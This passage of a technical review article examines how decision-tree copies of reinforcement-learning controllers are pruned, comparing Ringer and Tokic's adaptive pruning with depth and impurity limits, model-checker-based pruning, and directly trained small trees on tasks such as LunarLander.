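| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The tree lost 44% of the return in HalfCheetah and 54% in Walker2d, both simulated robots that run or walk. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few. That is plausible, because each leaf holds one fixed action, and a robot with six motors needs many different actions to move smoothly. The tree lost nothing in Swimmer, a simpler robot with two motors. Kohler and colleagues similarly found that several kinds of small policy almost always matched the network on simple control tasks but on average fell short of it on simulated robots and Atari games.

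In LunarLander, the tree did much better than the network it copied. Ringer and Tokic think the network may have overfitted, so that a coarser copy generalized better.

A "solved" score can hide these losses. Gymnasium sets no such score for Walker2d, so Ringer and Tokic chose 1,500 and advise treating it with caution. The tree passes this threshold with less than half the network's return.

### Three ways to choose what to cut

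Ringer and Tokic compare three pruning methods, and after each cut they also merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action.

The simplest pruning method limits the tree's depth by replacing everything below a chosen level with leaves. Each new leaf takes the most common action among the recorded states that reach it. A tree limited to a depth of five has at most 32 leaves. The method treats all branches alike, so it may cut a vital test at level six and keep a useless one at level four.

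Another method limits impurity, which measures how mixed the recorded actions are at a node. It uses the Gini index,

$$1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^2,$$

where *p_k* is the share of the node's recorded states in which the network took action *k*. If the network went right in half the states and left in the other half, the impurity is 0.5. If it went right in 98 states out of 100 and braked in two, the impurity is 1 − 0.98² − 0.02², or about 0.04. With a limit of 0.05, the method turns that node into a leaf that always goes right. This is a good bargain unless the two braking states are the ones just in front of a wall.

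Their own method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning, uses the controller's behaviour as well as the tree:

1. It runs the policy and counts how often each node comes into use.
2. It removes a batch of the least used nodes. The first batch is about the square root of the tree's size, rounded down to a power of two, which gives 32 for a tree with 1,024 leaves.
3. It runs the pruned policy and keeps the change if the return is high enough.
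4. If the return is too low, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, if necessary down to single nodes.

The algorithm sets aside nodes it couldn't remove and retries them when it runs out of other candidates. It stops when it can't remove any more nodes.

Testing nodes in batches saves many simulation runs. If one node in a batch of 32 is essential and the rest are harmless, repeated halving finds it in 11 runs, while testing the nodes one by one takes 32. If all 32 are harmless, a single run is enough.

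Ringer and Tokic report that the adaptive method did best in most tasks. In CartPole, it reduced the tree to six leaves without hurting performance. With all three methods, the return dropped sharply in most tasks once pruning passed a certain point.

### How much loss the algorithm accepts

After edit number *i*, the pruned tree must earn at least

$$R_{\min,i}=\min\bigl(\max(R_{i-1}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\bigr).$$

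Here *R_{i−1}* is the return before the edit. The other terms depend on *R_base*, the return of the original tree, and on two settings, δ and φ:

- Δ = δ|*R_base*| is the most that one edit may lose.
- Φ = *R_base* − (1 − φ)|*R_base*| is the lowest return the algorithm will ever accept.
- Γ = *R_base* − Δ is the highest return it will ever demand.

For the spacecraft tree, which has a base return of 236.5, setting δ to 0.05 and φ to 0.7 makes Δ 11.8 and Φ 165.6. Before the first edit, the previous return is the base return, so Γ is 236.5 − 11.8 = 224.7, and the pruned tree needs a return of at least that much. If its return is 226.9, it passes, and the next tree needs at least 226.9 − 11.8 = 215.1.

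The limit can fall this way with every edit until Φ stops it. Six edits that each lost the full 11.8 points would bring the return down to 165.6, and the algorithm would then reject any edit that lowered it further. Γ matters when a tree scores unusually well by chance. Without Γ, a return of 250 would raise the minimum for the next tree to 238.2, which is more than the original tree scored.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses a different rule, which takes the *smaller* of *R_{i−1}* − Δ and Φ and has no Γ. With the same settings, the first edit could lower the return to 165.6, and each later edit could lower it by another 11.8, with no lower limit. Anyone who reimplements the method should use the formula above.

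Ringer and Tokic don't report their values of δ and φ, but we can estimate bounds from their results. At one point, removing a single leaf lowered the return from 206.4 to 168.2, and elsewhere the return fell as low as 136.8. If the algorithm followed the formula and used these returns, δ was at least 0.16 and φ at most 0.58, which allowed much larger losses than in the example.

### An uneven path down

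These are some of the trees that the adaptive method produced for LunarLanderContinuous, in which the engines can fire at any strength. A return of 200 counts as solving the task.

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 769 | 230.6 | 110.2 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
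| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

Pruning the first third of the leaves barely affected control. By the time the tree was down to 126 leaves, the controller no longer solved the task. It solved the task again at 32 leaves but failed at 31.

The large standard deviations probably mean that some flights end in a crash. For example, if a good flight scored 260 points and a failed one scored −50, a controller that failed in 31% of its flights would average 164 with a standard deviation of 143, close to the figures for 126 leaves. An engineer who saw only the average might imagine a slightly clumsy landing every time, when about a third of the flights could be crashing and the rest landing well.

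Some of the unevenness is surely due to chance. Ringer and Tokic don't say how many episodes they ran per tree. If they ran 100, the 32-leaf tree's average return has a standard error of about 9 points, so its true return could easily be below 200. With ten episodes, the standard error would be 29. The 32-leaf tree also stands out because it scored best among its neighbours, so luck probably raised its score.

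But the recovery between 126 and 32 leaves may be partly real, because branches of a controller depend on each other. For example, a branch that fires the main engine hard might be safe only because another branch then straightens the craft. If pruning removes the straightening branch, the hard burn does more harm than good, and removing the hard burn too would raise the return. Ringer and Tokic also saw pruning raise the return in Acrobot, and suggest that it removed overfitted branches.

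Noise affects the algorithm's choices as well as the published table. With 100 independent episodes per tree and a standard deviation of 95.5, the difference between two average returns has a standard error of 13.5 points, which is more than the 11.8-point loss allowed per edit when δ is 0.05. At the first step, the algorithm would reject about one in five harmless edits and accept about a quarter of those that reduce the true average return by 20 points. Reducing the standard error to 4 points would take over 1,100 episodes per tree.

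### Why rarely used nodes can matter most

A controller that flies well seldom tips over, so it seldom uses the branch that rights the craft. The adaptive method therefore makes that branch one of the first candidates for removal. Ringer and Tokic recognize that some rarely used nodes are crucial, so they measure the return after each cut.

Hu and colleagues derive a formula for what is lost when one deletes parts of a weighted mixture of programs. The same reasoning applies to a tree. If *T* is the original and *T′* the pruned tree, the change in return is

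$$J(T')-J(T)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim T'}\bigl[Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)\bigr],$$

where *a* and *a′* are the actions the two trees take in state *s*, *Q* is the return to expect if the controller takes that action and then follows the original tree, and γ is the discount factor. The loss therefore depends on how often the trees disagree multiplied by how much each disagreement costs. With γ at 0.99, a wrong action that costs 50 points in 0.1% of states lowers the return by 100 × 0.001 × 50 = 5 points.

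The average is taken over the states that the *pruned* tree visits, but the algorithm counted visits using the tree from before the cut. Suppose the craft was badly tilted 0.1% of the time before the cut and 1% of the time after it, because it stays tilted for longer without the righting branch. The loss is then 50 points instead of 5, an increase that can't be predicted from the original visit counts.

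A better pruning order would consider how serious a mistake would be. A pruner could reverse the rule that Roth and colleagues use to grow a tree, and start by removing tests that are both rarely reached and unimportant.

### Pruning with a model of the task

With a complete model of the task, one can calculate the effect of each cut instead of estimating it from noisy episodes. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model checker, a program that calculates from the model how well a policy will perform. The user sets the largest acceptable loss, ε. The tool tries replacing each test that has two leaves below it with a single leaf, checks every resulting tree, and keeps the one that loses least. It repeats this until any further cut would push the total loss from all cuts above ε.

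In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. An older version of the tool represents the best policy with 33 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. The new version needs only 21 with no loss, partly because it ignores places the robot never visits. If the user allows the chance of success to fall by 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the policy becomes "go up to the top edge, then right to the side, then down".

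Across 38 test problems, pruning shrank the trees by 16% to 58% on average, depending on the settings. Because pruning was slow, the tool attempted it only on trees with fewer than 50 nodes, where it removed between half and four-fifths of the nodes. Kinská and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier method that relies on how often a simulation visits each state. Its trees sometimes lost more performance than allowed, which supports the worry about pruning rarely visited nodes.

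Some rarely used branches can be pruned with little effect on control. In a model of two stations that share a communication line, a five-node tree includes a branch for collisions. Raising the allowed loss from 0.000001 to 0.01 removes that branch and leaves three nodes. If the smaller tree names an unavailable action, the controller picks an available one at random. This barely increases the expected time, but an engineer can no longer learn from the tree what happens after a collision.

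The method needs a model with a finite number of states. The spacecraft and the walking robots don't have one, so simulation is the only practical check for them.

### Would it be better to train a small tree directly?

Pruning starts with a tree for one policy, but the best small tree may represent a different policy. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot in a slippery maze in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, only 4% more, by avoiding an awkward staircase-shaped passage that the best policy uses. Removing tests from the deeper tree may never produce this other route.

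The same tool can repair a large tree piece by piece. It takes a subtree and searches for a smaller replacement, accepting a small loss in performance. This reduced one tree from 236 tests to 22 in half an hour, and another from 841 to 452 in an hour. Both reduced trees kept about 99% of the best possible performance. The method works like pruning but can also replace old tests with new ones.

Searching for the best tree is feasible only when a very small tree is enough. *In Search of Trees* (2024) describes a search that is guaranteed to find the best tree for given starting states and a given list of thresholds, if the task is deterministic. It found a depth-three tree that balances CartPole for 10,000 steps, 20 times the usual limit. On MountainCar, the search took 6 seconds with five thresholds per quantity and 446 seconds with twenty. Search time grows exponentially with the size of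 the tree, so finding the best 32-leaf tree would take too long.

Faster methods lack the guarantee. *SPOT* (2025) improves a tree of depth three in repeated rounds, and its results show that starting from an existing tree can help or hurt. On a model of the FireWire communication protocol, the normalized return was 0.64 when the method started from a tree that another program had found and −0.01 when it started from a random policy. On a small game between a tiger and an antelope, the return was 0.65 with the existing tree and 0.84 with a random policy.

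For tasks without a model, *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains a tree of single-variable tests by the method normally used for neural networks. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes. In Pendulum they scored −323, compared with −191 for a neural network and −1,251 for distilled trees of depth 5, which averaged about 60 nodes. Direct training was therefore far better than distillation at about the same size in this task, but the two were about equal in a continuous version of MountainCar.

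More of the studies use LunarLander than any other task. Every row below is for the version with four fixed actions, except the row for the pruned tree.

| Tree | Size | Return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringer and Tokic, distilled | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |
| Ringer and Tokic, distilled and pruned (continuous version) | 32 leaves | 206 | 262 |
| Hu and colleagues, distilled with VIPER | up to 64 leaves | 164 | 283 |
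| Distilled for comparison with SYMPOL | up to 256 leaves | −150 | 241 |
| Distilled for comparison with SYMPOL | up to 32 leaves | −197 | 241 |
| SYMPOL, trained directly | about 50 nodes (average over all tasks) | −57 | 241 |

SYMPOL beat the distilled trees in its own study but did much worse than the pruned tree, which has 32 leaves (63 nodes). The studies used different networks, amounts of training and versions of the game, so this doesn't prove that pruning is better. The scores of distilled trees alone range from −197 to 233, so the details of the distillation seem to matter at least as much as the size. Ringer and Tokic compare their pruning methods with each other, but not with a tree that had 32 leaves from the start. Settling the question would require distilling one network into a large tree and pruning it to 32 leaves, distilling the same network straight into a 32-leaf tree,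 training a third tree of that size directly, and testing all three from the same starting states.

One can also prune a tree and then tune what is left. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a method that does this for trees with more complicated tests. Tuning can't always undo the damage. When Hu and colleagues cut the four-legged robot's mixture of programs down to one, its return collapsed to −506, and further training raised it only to −224. In a task about finding a key and opening a door, the same kind of cut lowered the return from 0.63 to 0.32, but further training raised it to 0.66.

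### Does the record of edits help a reader?

Ringer and Tokic argue that pruning has an advantage over training a small tree directly because it leaves a record of each accepted edit and its measured return. A person can compare two successive trees to see which branch the edit removed and how much it reduced the return.

The pruning record could be useful near the end of the process. An engineer who sees the return drop from 206 to 168 when one leaf is removed can look up the lost test, rerun both trees to rule out bad luck, and perhaps learn what prevents a crash. A small tree trained directly has no such record. The early part of the record is less helpful. Going from 1,024 leaves to 32 removes 992, many in batches, and checking every edit would mean reading most of the large tree that pruning was supposed to spare the engineer. The measured return can also show only that a cut did little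 harm in the test episodes, not why the branch was there.

The readability of the final trees is still an assumption. Ringer and Tokic measure it only by the number of leaves, and they tested no readers. Kohler and colleagues criticize earlier papers for relying on a count of nodes in this way. With the same 32 leaves, a tree may need five tests for every action or, if it is a long chain, as many as 31 for some actions. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that people might find a larger tree easier if it tests quantities they understand, and they leave studies with readers for later.
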